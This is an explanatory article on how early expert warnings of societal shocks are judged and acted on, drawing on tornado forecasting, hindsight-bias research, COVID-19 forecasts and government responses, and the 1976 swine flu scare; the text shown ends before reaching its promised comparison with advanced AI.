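# Early expert warnings of large societal shocks, and whether advanced AI is a similar case

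## What is an early expert warning, and how is its success judged?

An early expert warning is a statement by people with relevant knowledge that a serious harm is likely or possible, made before most of the public or government accepts it. Epidemiologists, atmospheric chemists, economists and intelligence officers have given such warnings, some right and some wrong. In the 2020s, some AI researchers are giving them about their own field. People who study these warnings want to know how often they are correct, and why governments so often fail to act on the correct ones.

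### Signals, forecasts and warnings

A signal is a piece of data, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases or a rise in mortgage arrears. A forecast turns signals into a probability, such as a 10% chance of gusts above 90 km/h tomorrow. A warning is a forecast addressed to someone who could act on it. A laboratory may hold data for weeks before anyone works out what they imply, and a forecaster may publish an estimate that no minister sees. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) argues that when a government fails to act, scholars of conflict prevention tend to blame a lack of political will and seldom ask whether anyone gave the government a proper warning.

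There is no agreed definition of a warning, as Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* acknowledges. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found little agreement even within the US intelligence agencies. One directive defined warning as the measures and information that keep the president and the armed forces from being surprised, while the Defense Department defines it as a distinct communication to a decision-maker about a threat. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, so an accurate report that nobody believed is at least a partial failure. This standard is demanding and hard to reconcile with the rule Western intelligence services try to follow of informing policy without recommending it, but it usefully separates whether a warning was accurate from whether it persuaded anyone.

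### Who counts as an expert

The political scientist Philip Tetlock began running forecasting tournaments in 1984. He compared informed laypeople with experts, a group in which he included government officials, journalists and academics. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* reports that, over two decades, the experts forecast terribly. Knowing how something works is a different skill from estimating how likely an event is. A virologist may understand exactly how a virus enters a cell but have no special insight into whether a health ministry will close schools. An expert warning therefore deserves most weight on the points that the expert's own knowledge covers.

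Experts also disagree with one another. *Warnings*, a book by the former US officials Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, is about people they call Cassandras, after the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Big Think describes Cassandras as experts with strong data whom other experts dismiss. In such cases both sides have credentials, so it matters how many specialists share the alarm and what objections the others raise.

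Someone who has worked on a hazard for decades notices things that outsiders miss, but may also have grants, a reputation or a company that depends on whether other people take the hazard seriously. For example, a writer in The Cipher Brief who spent nearly three decades in US intelligence argues that analysts usually see threats coming and that policymakers then fail to act. Few people are better placed to know, but the conclusion also clears the writer's former profession of blame. Such an interest is a reason to look for evidence that people without the same stake can check, though it does not make the claim false.

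### From detection to response

Protection from a hazard depends on five steps: detection, warning, reception, decision and response. Proctor reports that a CIA study called a similar sequence a "fragile chain of warning", because a break at any step can lead to failure. The warning-response gap is the delay or failure between a warning and the action it calls for.

Detection fails when nobody collects the data or nobody can pick out the relevant parts. Warning fails when people who have seen the danger stay silent, hedge so much that the message is lost, or speak at the wrong time. Reginald Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War, held that intelligence must "bark at the right time". Analysts risk a reputation for false alarms if they warn too early, but waiting for certainty leaves no time to act.

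Reception fails when the message never reaches the right person, or when that person doesn't believe it. Proctor quotes a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

A decision-maker can also believe a warning and still do nothing. The Cipher Brief attributes this to uneven consequences. A policymaker who acts on a warning that comes to nothing faces visible, personal consequences, while those of failing to act on a correct one are spread across colleagues, predecessors and the institution. Often, too, no one is responsible for turning warnings into decisions. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence publicly identified the likely invasion and its timing, yet governments imposed the heaviest sanctions only after troops had crossed the border. The writer's team at a large company had made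 the same forecast, and the company moved its people in time. The difference was in how the governments and the company responded to the forecast, though nobody can show that earlier sanctions would have stopped the invasion.

At the last step, the response can be too small, too late or poorly followed. PreventionWeb's *Why don't people always act on early warnings?* describes people who receive accurate flood and storm alerts but delay leaving because they underestimate their own risk or distrust the source.

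### Four outcomes

One of the oldest attempts to score warnings involved tornado forecasts. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting twice a day whether tornadoes would strike in each of eighteen districts. The table shows the four possible outcomes, depending on whether someone warns and whether the event happens. It includes Finley's totals from CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research body.

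| | Harm comes if nobody acts | Harm does not come even if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning (28) | False alarm (72) |
| **No warning** | Miss (23) | Correct silence (2,680) |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts Gilbert's argument that Finley had treated a rare event and its absence as equally hard to predict.

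Other calculations from the same four numbers are more informative. Finley caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens in the whole class of cases, was only 1.8% of forecast periods. When Finley forecast a tornado, the chance of one was 28%, about fifteen times the base rate. So a forecaster can be wrong most times he raises the alarm and still give people a lot of information. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the losses from acting and from waiting. Together these set an action threshold, the lowest probability of harm at which acting early loses less on average than waiting.

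Warnings about whole societies are much harder to score. Finley made 2,803 forecasts in three months, whereas a specialist on banking crises may see two crises in a career. Nobody counts the times when specialists correctly gave no warning. A specialist who gives a disaster a 20% chance has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen. Such forecasts can only be judged in bulk, by their calibration, meaning that about a fifth of the events a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen.

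### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Finley's forecasts had no effect on the tornadoes, but a warning about an epidemic or a bank run can change the event itself, and then the table is hard to fill in. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses an example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and many switch to other crops, so the glut never comes. The forecast looks wrong at harvest time, even though it was sound when the economist made it.

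A self-defeating warning is a correct warning that looks wrong afterwards because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Buck tests for this by asking what would have happened had the prediction stayed private. Harel adds that people must have changed their behaviour because they believed the prediction. If an economist predicted a wheat glut and hail prevented it, the prediction would have failed by chance rather than because farmers believed it.

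A warning's success is hard to judge because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. False alarms and successful warnings both leave a record of an alarm, some expense and no disaster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one critic dismissed the reaction as "corona hype". The Conversation's *A strange paradox* objects that this left out the additional Italians who would have died without the measures the critic condemned. The same reasoning can also excuse a failed prediction, since anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. Such a claim needs independent support: proof that people took measures large enough to matter, a known mechanism by which those measures work, and ideally a comparable place that did nothing and suffered for it.

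### Hindsight and the selection of famous cases

Anyone who looks back at old warnings is subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was easier to foresee than it was. Baruch Fischhoff tested this in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Participants read a short account of an obscure event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Some were first told which outcome had supposedly occurred. Those told nothing gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it occurred, whether or not that was true. The average increase was 10.8 percentage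 points. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they could not fully do so.

Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and a fairly large effect. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) also reproduced the bias in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, both when the same people judged before and after learning the outcome and when different groups did. The bias is probably real, but its strength is somewhat uncertain.

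Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced the work. Wohlstetter showed how signals that look unmistakable after an attack had been lost in noise before it, so officials who missed them can look more negligent than they were. The best protection against this bias is a dated record of what people said, preferably with a numerical estimate.

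The second distortion lies in which cases people remember. Clarke and Eddy's book describes experts whom officials ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Garber's review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), explains that they used these cases to draw up a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors for spotting the next such expert. The factors include a predicted event that has never happened before and a predictor with an off-putting personality, but plenty of people who turn out to be wrong also fit that description. Bayesian Investor, in *Book review* (2018), credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average judgment in picking warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they do it.

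A list of experts who were ignored but proved correct cannot show how often expert warnings are right. Twenty correct warnings would be half the total if experts had given forty of similar weight, but only one in two hundred if they had given four thousand. To find the rate, a researcher has to collect all the warnings of a certain kind, including the forgotten ones, and check how each one turned out.

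A famous correct prediction can even count against the person who made it, because the traits that lead someone to make unusual predictions produce many misses along with the occasional success. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang make this argument in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* and test it on economists' forecasts of inflation and interest rates in the *Wall Street Journal*. One forecaster correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, and credited a conversation with a maker of $250 jeans who could not keep up with demand. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that the same forecaster had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding periods. Denrell says in an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had by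 far the worst overall record.

This is a good reason to distrust a reputation that rests on one success, but a weaker reason to dismiss people who warn of rare disasters. The economists were forecasting a number, and being too high or too low counted against them. Someone who warns of catastrophes is more like Finley, who was worth listening to despite his many false alarms.

### Why the danger can look small

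Some harms grow exponentially, which means that they double over and over in a fixed period, the doubling time. If N₀ is the amount at the start and d is the doubling time, the amount after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, use the example of a country with 974 infections that double every three days. After thirty days, or ten doublings, the total is 974 × 2¹⁰, or about 997,000. On day 15 it is only about 31,000, roughly 3% of the final total, and on day 21 it is still only an eighth. Anyone who gives a warning on day 15 is describing a problem that looks minor to everybody else.

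Most people do not grasp exponential growth intuitively. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele asked 459 Swiss students to estimate the number of cases in an epidemic on day 30. The median guess was 15,000 among students told that cases grew by 26% a day. When the same growth was described as doubling every three days, the median guess rose to 256,000, which was still far too low. Training offers only limited protection, as *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that this tendency to underestimate has been found even in people with an advanced education in mathematics.

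The formula holds only while the doubling time stays the same, and in practice something always lengthens it eventually. An epidemic slows when people keep apart or when fewer people are left to infect. An expert who extends the curve without considering what might slow the growth will raise false alarms.

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Challenges in control of Covid-19* that cases in Europe at first doubled about every three days, and that control measures typically took nine days to show any effect in the figures. A government that waited until the case count looked alarming could therefore expect three more doublings, or about eight times as many cases, before it knew whether its measures were working.

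## Who saw COVID-19 coming, and what did governments do?

The early response to COVID-19 is unusually well documented. The World Health Organization (WHO) knew of the outbreak by the end of December 2019 and issued its highest alert a month later. Most governments then waited until March 2020 to take strong measures. Specialists recognised the danger early, but most of the numerical estimates they recorded at the time were too low. The story is often summarised as "the experts knew and nobody listened", which leaves out these underestimates.

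### From the first notices to the word "pandemic"

In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked for an independent review of the pandemic response. In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response compiled a chronology from published studies, interviews and internal WHO documents.

In the second half of December 2019, hospitals in the Chinese city of Wuhan admitted patients with pneumonia that doctors could not explain. On 24 December, doctors sent a private laboratory a sample from a patient who was not responding to the usual treatments. Sequencing of samples like this one pointed to a new coronavirus resembling the one that causes SARS, which had killed 774 people in 2003. Many of the patients had visited the same seafood market, but some had not. One woman had been there without her husband and son, yet all three had similar chest scans. By the end of the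 month there were signs, though no proof, that the virus was passing from person to person.

On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent two urgent notices to the city's hospitals. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning, and the WHO learned of the outbreak in three ways that day. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw the media reports and emailed the WHO for more information. ProMED, a website that circulates outbreak news, posted a machine translation of the article, and a system that scans open sources passed it to WHO headquarters. The WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission describing 27 cases. Detection had worked well, since anyone who followed outbreak news could have known about the cluster within about a day of the first notice.

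Another three weeks passed before the public learned how the virus spread. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January, received details of 44 cases on 3 January and alerted all governments on 5 January. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January, and Japan reported a case on 16 January. On 20 January, Chinese health experts said on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, when China had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths.

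The WHO's formal alarm at the time was the Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC), which the director-general could declare after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring one. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared a PHEIC on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

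The Independent Panel believes that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. In the first weeks of January, the WHO told countries that human-to-human spread was possible, which was an accurate summary of the evidence. The Panel argues that the WHO should have told them to assume such spread until evidence showed otherwise, because new respiratory viruses of this kind usually pass between people. It also believes that the international rules made this harder, because they required step-by-step verification and focused more on what countries should avoid doing, such as restricting travel, than on what they should do.

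By 4 February, China had reported 20,471 confirmed cases and 425 deaths, and 24 other countries had reported a total of 176 cases. On 11 March, with 118,000 cases reported in 114 countries, the WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning, since the international rules did not use or define it. Many governments took concerted action only after this announcement, although the WHO's highest official alert had already been in force for six weeks.

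### What the forecasters expected

Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. On 20 February 2020 they gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 reported cases a month later, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recounts in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), a public version of the same question, shows that the WHO's count passed 200,000 on 19 March.

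The forecast was more reasonable than it looks. In mid-February the official case count was about 67,000, nearly all of it in China, where the lockdown was reducing transmission. To pass 200,000, the count had to triple, mostly through growth in other countries. Those countries were finding few cases, partly because they at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently come from Wuhan.

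One failed forecast at 3% does not prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, but they were also slow to change their minds. Two weeks later they saw nothing to revise, according to *New blog*, a note from the Winton Centre, a risk communication centre at Cambridge University. *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), from the consultancy Eurasia Group, reported that on 13 March they still gave only a 13% chance of more than 200,000 cases by 20 March. According to its commentary, the total stood at 125,288 and had grown by about 7,000 in a day, a rate that would bring it to around 190,000 by the deadline, though growth could easily speed up. To pass 200,000 by 19 March, the count had to rise by more than 10,000 a day on average.

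Forecasts of the wider consequences were too optimistic as well. Eurasia Group reported that on 6 March the superforecasters gave a 51% chance that the euro area would get through to the end of 2020 without a quarter of economic contraction. The pandemic caused the largest simultaneous contraction of national economies since the Great Depression. Investors, who had money at stake, did no better. Alexander notes that the stock market reached a record high on 12 February and did not fall steeply until mid-March. Even the people who wrote forecasting questions set the answer ranges too low. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) asked on 21 February how many deaths the WHO would report by 1 June. Reported deaths had reached the winning range, "more than 5,500", by 15 March, eleven weeks before that date.

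### How infectious-disease modellers did

None of these forecasters had to know anything about epidemics. The best record of what specialists expected comes from McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. Between 18 February and mid-May 2020 they ran thirteen weekly surveys of researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease. Forty-one people took part, between 15 and 22 of them in any one week. In the early surveys each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest value for each quantity, and McAndrew and Reich turned these into a probability distribution. They then averaged the experts' distributions. If f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on up to f_E(x) are the probabilities that E experts give to an outcome x, the pooled probability is

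f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_E(x)] / E

A pooled forecast like this is wide when individual experts are unsure, and also when each is confident but they disagree with one another.

Every Monday and Tuesday the experts forecast how many confirmed US cases there would be by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, the middle value of the pooled forecast was on average 51% too low. In the other nine it was within 2.5% on average, partly because high and low errors cancelled out. All thirteen outcomes fell within the forecast's 90% interval, the range it gave a 90% chance of containing the outcome. If the intervals were perfectly calibrated and the weeks independent, this would happen about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25), so the result is consistent with good calibration, although McAndrew and Reich suspect that the ranges were a little too wide.

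Another forecast from the same project was much less accurate. On 16 and 17 March, eighteen of the experts forecast the total number of US cases that would be officially reported by 29 March. The blog Power Line, citing the news site FiveThirtyEight, gives their consensus as about 20,000, with an 80% interval from 10,500 to 81,500. The official count was already 33,000 by 23 March. On 29 March it reached 139,061, about seven times the central estimate. Hot Air's *Experts polled two weeks ago badly underestimated* (2020) emphasized the error. UnHerd gives a lower count for that day, 122,653, and reports that only three of the eighteen experts had given a range that included it.

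Both results are correct. The weekly forecasts were made about six days ahead, while the one that failed was made nearly two weeks ahead. When cases are growing exponentially, an error in the growth rate compounds, so a forecast that is half the true figure after one week will be a quarter of it after two if the error persists. The failed forecast also used an 80% interval, which is narrower than a 90% one and should miss one time in five.

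*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 outbreak* (McAndrew and Reich, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the weekly series' forecast for 29 March came from the following survey. According to Hot Air, the panel's estimate by then was 117,000, only 16% too low. The experts were therefore badly wrong about that Sunday thirteen days ahead but fairly close six days ahead. A government ordering ventilators or planning hospital space would have needed the thirteen-day forecast.

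Part of the error arose because a country that tests more people reports more cases, and nobody in mid-March knew how fast US testing would expand. But the experts also badly overestimated the share of US infections that tests had found. In surveys from early March to late April, the panel's middle estimate of that share was between 6% and 16%. Some later reconstructions suggest that it may have been as low as 0.1% at the start of this period. Most of these reconstructions put total infections in early March at 100 to 1,000 times what the panel and the computer models of the day estimated. The reconstructions are uncertain too, but the virus was almost certainly far more widespread than specialists realised.

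The panel did best on the most important question, which was how many people would die of COVID-19 in the United States by the end of the year. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 had died, it gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The actual number was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The panel's central estimates, which ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, were again too low, but they were high enough that readers would have expected a disaster.

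### Experts and the public compared

A British survey shows how much specialist knowledge helped. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public four questions for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Each person gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows each group's middle estimate and how many people's ranges contained the outcome. The number of deaths is a direct count, but the other outcomes rely on fatality rates that a team at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020.

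| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by 31 December 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by 31 December 2020 | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

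The experts were closer on every question. They expected, roughly correctly, a disease that would infect millions and kill about one in a hundred of those infected. The public expected a much deadlier disease that would infect few people. Being good with numbers did little to make up for not knowing the subject, since members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test still gave a median estimate of only 25,000 deaths. Recchia and colleagues also mention a German survey from mid-March 2020, in which the public gave a median estimate of deaths for the whole year that the actual count passed sixteen days later.

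The experts were still far too confident. About three-quarters of their ranges for UK deaths should have contained the outcome, but only 36% did. In the American surveys, the pooled range contained the outcome every week because it reflected the disagreement between experts. A minister who consults only one epidemiologist gets a range more like the individual British ones.

Two features of the British survey limit what it shows about the people who advised the government. Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and the group contained 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists. They also asked about deaths up to the end of December. That number depended on what ministers would do in the autumn, which even an expert who understood the virus perfectly could misjudge.

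### Who warned and who reassured

Some epidemiologists described the danger in public well before governments acted. On 15 February, Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19* quoted a Harvard epidemiologist's warning to the *Wall Street Journal* that a global pandemic was likely and, if it came, would probably infect 40% to 70% of the world's people within a year. By 3 March, according to The Washington Post's *How bad will the coronavirus outbreak get in the U.S.?* (2020), infectious-disease experts were projecting a pandemic possibly on the scale of the 1957 influenza but unlikely to be as catastrophic as that of 1918.

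Tetlock drew a similar distinction later that spring, when superforecasters were often predicting the course of the epidemic better than scientists. Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* quotes him as saying that "the experts were really good at warning us about the fundamental danger," but he thought they might be less good at adapting as the situation changed.

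Several of the people best remembered for warning early were not epidemiologists. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in February that people had a civic duty to prepare. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on 6 February that the virus probably would not become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and then advised stocking up on essentials. In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists others who saw the danger sooner than most, including Bill Gates, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and the economist Robin Hanson. Aaronson did not see it early himself. When a friend asked him about the risk on 4 February, he replied within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater one, and by late March both of the friend's parents had COVID-19.

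Aaronson concluded that people should trust individuals with good judgment over official bodies. When a reader asked how many people similar to those proved right had been wrong, Aaronson had no count. Aaronson also acknowledged that many medical experts had been right very early, including Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, but that few of them held power in the organisations responsible. The contrast between foolish experts and wise amateurs is therefore wrong. Alexander suspects that the outsiders thought disaster no more likely than epidemiologists did, but were more willing to act on a small chance of it.

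Much of the reassurance came from the press. Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex collects examples from early 2020, including a Vox tweet answering "No" to the question of whether this would be a deadly pandemic, and a complaint in the Daily Beast that the virus was getting more attention than flu, "the real threat". Journalists later said they had been repeating what the WHO, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and leading epidemiologists told them, and Alexander believes them. If so, both the warnings and the reassurance came from people with real credentials.

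By 30 January, the WHO's expert committee knew that a dangerous new virus was spreading between people in several countries, and it advised governments how to respond. By mid-February, at least one prominent epidemiologist was saying a pandemic was likely. McAndrew and Reich's first survey began only on 18 February, so there is no comparable measure of how many specialists expected a pandemic in January, when a warning would have been most useful. Once specialists began to give numerical estimates, most underestimated how far the virus had already spread, how fast reported cases would rise and how many people would die.

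So the experts knew about the danger but not its size. Their central estimates were too low, and a government would have prepared much better by planning for the upper end of their ranges. On 30 March, for instance, the upper end of the American panel's 90% interval for deaths in 2020 was 1.7 million.

### The lost month

When it recommended the PHEIC, the WHO's committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". Only a minority of countries put together a comprehensive response, and a handful of these did so before they had a confirmed case. Most of the others waited until infection was widespread or hospitals were filling with very ill patients.

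It gives two reasons. Most governments did not appreciate how serious the threat was or know how to respond. And while the consequences remained uncertain, "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting. By then every government had received the warning, so the failures were in how they understood it and what they decided to do.

Waiting did harm partly because some preparations take a long time. In early February the WHO's director-general warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplies of face masks and protective suits. By March, manufacturers could meet only about 60% of the need. Vaccine research went much better. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund that governments and charities had created after the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic, was sponsoring some of the first vaccine candidates by 20 January, when there were fewer than 600 known cases in the world. It already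 had the money, and its purpose was to respond to new diseases, so it did not have to wait for anyone to agree that this one was an emergency.

There is some dispute about who was to blame. The Panel criticises the WHO for being too cautious in January, and the international rules for slowing it down. A stronger or clearer warning might have led some governments to act sooner. But as Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* notes, the Panel holds the member states mostly responsible. The dates support that view. If the WHO had declared the emergency on 22 January, governments would have had eight more days, but many of them let about six weeks pass after the actual declaration.

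### Governments that moved early

Taiwan and South Korea had the same public information as everyone else. Taiwan's disease control agency learned of the outbreak from media reports and wrote to the WHO the day they appeared. The Independent Panel lists South Korea among the countries that pursued "aggressive containment", meaning that they tried to stop the virus wherever it appeared. The others include New Zealand, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and China.

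These governments were no better than others at predicting the epidemic. They acted as a precaution, to gain time to learn more, and watched Wuhan, where the lockdown soon showed that strict measures could stop the virus. In 2020, many of them also adapted plans they had already made for SARS and MERS, two other coronavirus diseases. SARS had hit East and South-East Asia hardest in 2003, and governments there had since set up clear chains of command for outbreaks and put new central agencies in charge of health protection. The successful countries found cases quickly, traced contacts, gave infected people somewhere to isolate and supported those who had to stay at home. Neither closing schools nor requiring masks worked on its own.

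The Panel supports its case for speed with a review of 28 countries, which it chose to include the best, worst and middling results in deaths per head. Choosing countries by outcome makes it easy to find a trait that the successful ones share, even if it didn't cause their success. Countries that acted early also tended to have recent experience of epidemics and governments that could coordinate a response, so the review cannot show how much of their success came from speed alone. The Panel also found that some countries that started late went on to do well. There is still a clear reason for early action to help, since contact tracing is manageable with a few dozen cases and often collapsed when countries tried to introduce it after the virus had spread widely.

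### The United Kingdom's response

The United Kingdom had strong scientific advice but still acted late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of the UK's four governments as repeatedly "too little, too late".

Few tests and weak surveillance were part of the problem, because they left UK ministers unaware of how far the virus was spreading. The health department gave ministers misleading assurances, and many in government believed the country was well prepared for a pandemic. The government first tried to slow the spread of the virus. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated and that this approach could overwhelm the health service.

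On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from one another and told households with symptoms to quarantine. It ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry rejects the view that the lockdown was a mistake, because by then all four governments had clear and compelling advice that they needed one. It criticises them for having left themselves no alternative. If they had brought in restrictions sooner, when there were fewer cases, a mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

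Lack of information is a reasonable excuse for some of the delay in February and March, but a poor one for the autumn, when governments had tests, data and the experience of the first wave. The Welsh Government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not introduce a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. In England, the UK government imposed only weak restrictions despite warnings, and a second national lockdown followed on 5 November. The Inquiry believes that a short "circuit breaker" in late September or early October might have prevented the lockdown. All four governments were slow again late in the year when a more transmissible variant appeared, although the Inquiry considers such a variant entirely foreseeable.

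### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's best-known finding is that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. The executive summary of its report said that modelling "has established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage came from a paper by Knock and colleagues and from the evidence of Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London. The Inquiry worked out the number of deaths itself by comparing the model's estimate with the actual toll.

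Critics complained about this sentence to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics in the UK. Its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026 with two complaints about how it had presented the evidence (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). He did not challenge the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

Humpherson's first complaint was that "established" and "would have been reduced" sounded too certain and could mislead the public. The model's estimate depends on assumptions, such as how much people would have changed their behaviour without an order, and the usual margin of error does not capture all of the uncertainty about them. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive. Connah pointed out that the 800-page main report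 says more cautiously that an earlier lockdown "could have" saved 23,000 lives. Connah added that the Inquiry based its conclusion about timing on all the evidence it had heard, not on one model.

Simple arithmetic supports that last point. If cases were doubling every three days, as they were in much of Europe early in the epidemic, they would grow about fivefold in a week, so moving every measure forward by a week would have cut the first wave by around 80%. This is too crude to use as an estimate, because it assumes that nobody would have become more careful without being told to. But it shows that a week could matter a great deal, and the model's 48% is well below that 80%.

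The second complaint was that the 23,000 figure does not match the scenario in the executive summary, which reads as if England had locked down on 16 March with no measures before that. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier, to about 9 and 16 March. A lockdown on 16 March alone would presumably have saved fewer people. Connah replied that the published paper had not made this clear and that the point did not change the Inquiry's position.

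To save those 23,000 lives, ministers would have had to start acting around 9 March, two days before the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic and four days before it became clear that officials had badly underestimated the number of cases. They would have had to rely on the warnings they already had, without the figures that they eventually acted on.

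## What happened when specialists warned of earlier epidemics?

In 1976 the US government acted on a warning about a new virus before anyone knew how far it would spread, which most governments failed to do in February 2020. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine given to prevent it left several hundred people with a serious nerve disorder. Specialists later warned about AIDS, SARS, H1N1 influenza and Ebola. All four spread, but H1N1 was milder than many had feared, and SARS and Ebola killed far fewer people than they might have.

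### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, came down with respiratory illness, and one died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it.

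*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next from official files and interviews. By March, investigators knew of 13 men who had fallen ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no other person-to-person spread.

The warning came from influenza specialists. On the day of the CDC's finding, Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected of them, argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, a theory based on three examples, in 1946, 1957 and 1968. On 10 March a committee of outside experts met to advise the CDC. Kilbourne, who attended, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number aloud.

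Over the next five days, officials worded the warning much more confidently, although no new evidence had arrived. On 13 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memo in which he called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" and cited the death toll of 1918. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official how likely widespread swine flu was, and the official answered "unknown". Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

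Mathews had combined two separate uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. The chance of a repeat of 1918 is the chance that the virus would spread multiplied by the chance that it would be that deadly if it did. An expert who put both at 2% would have put the chance of a repeat at 1 in 2,500, and one who put both at 20% would have put it at 1 in 25. Few experts thought the virus would be very severe, but none could rule that out.

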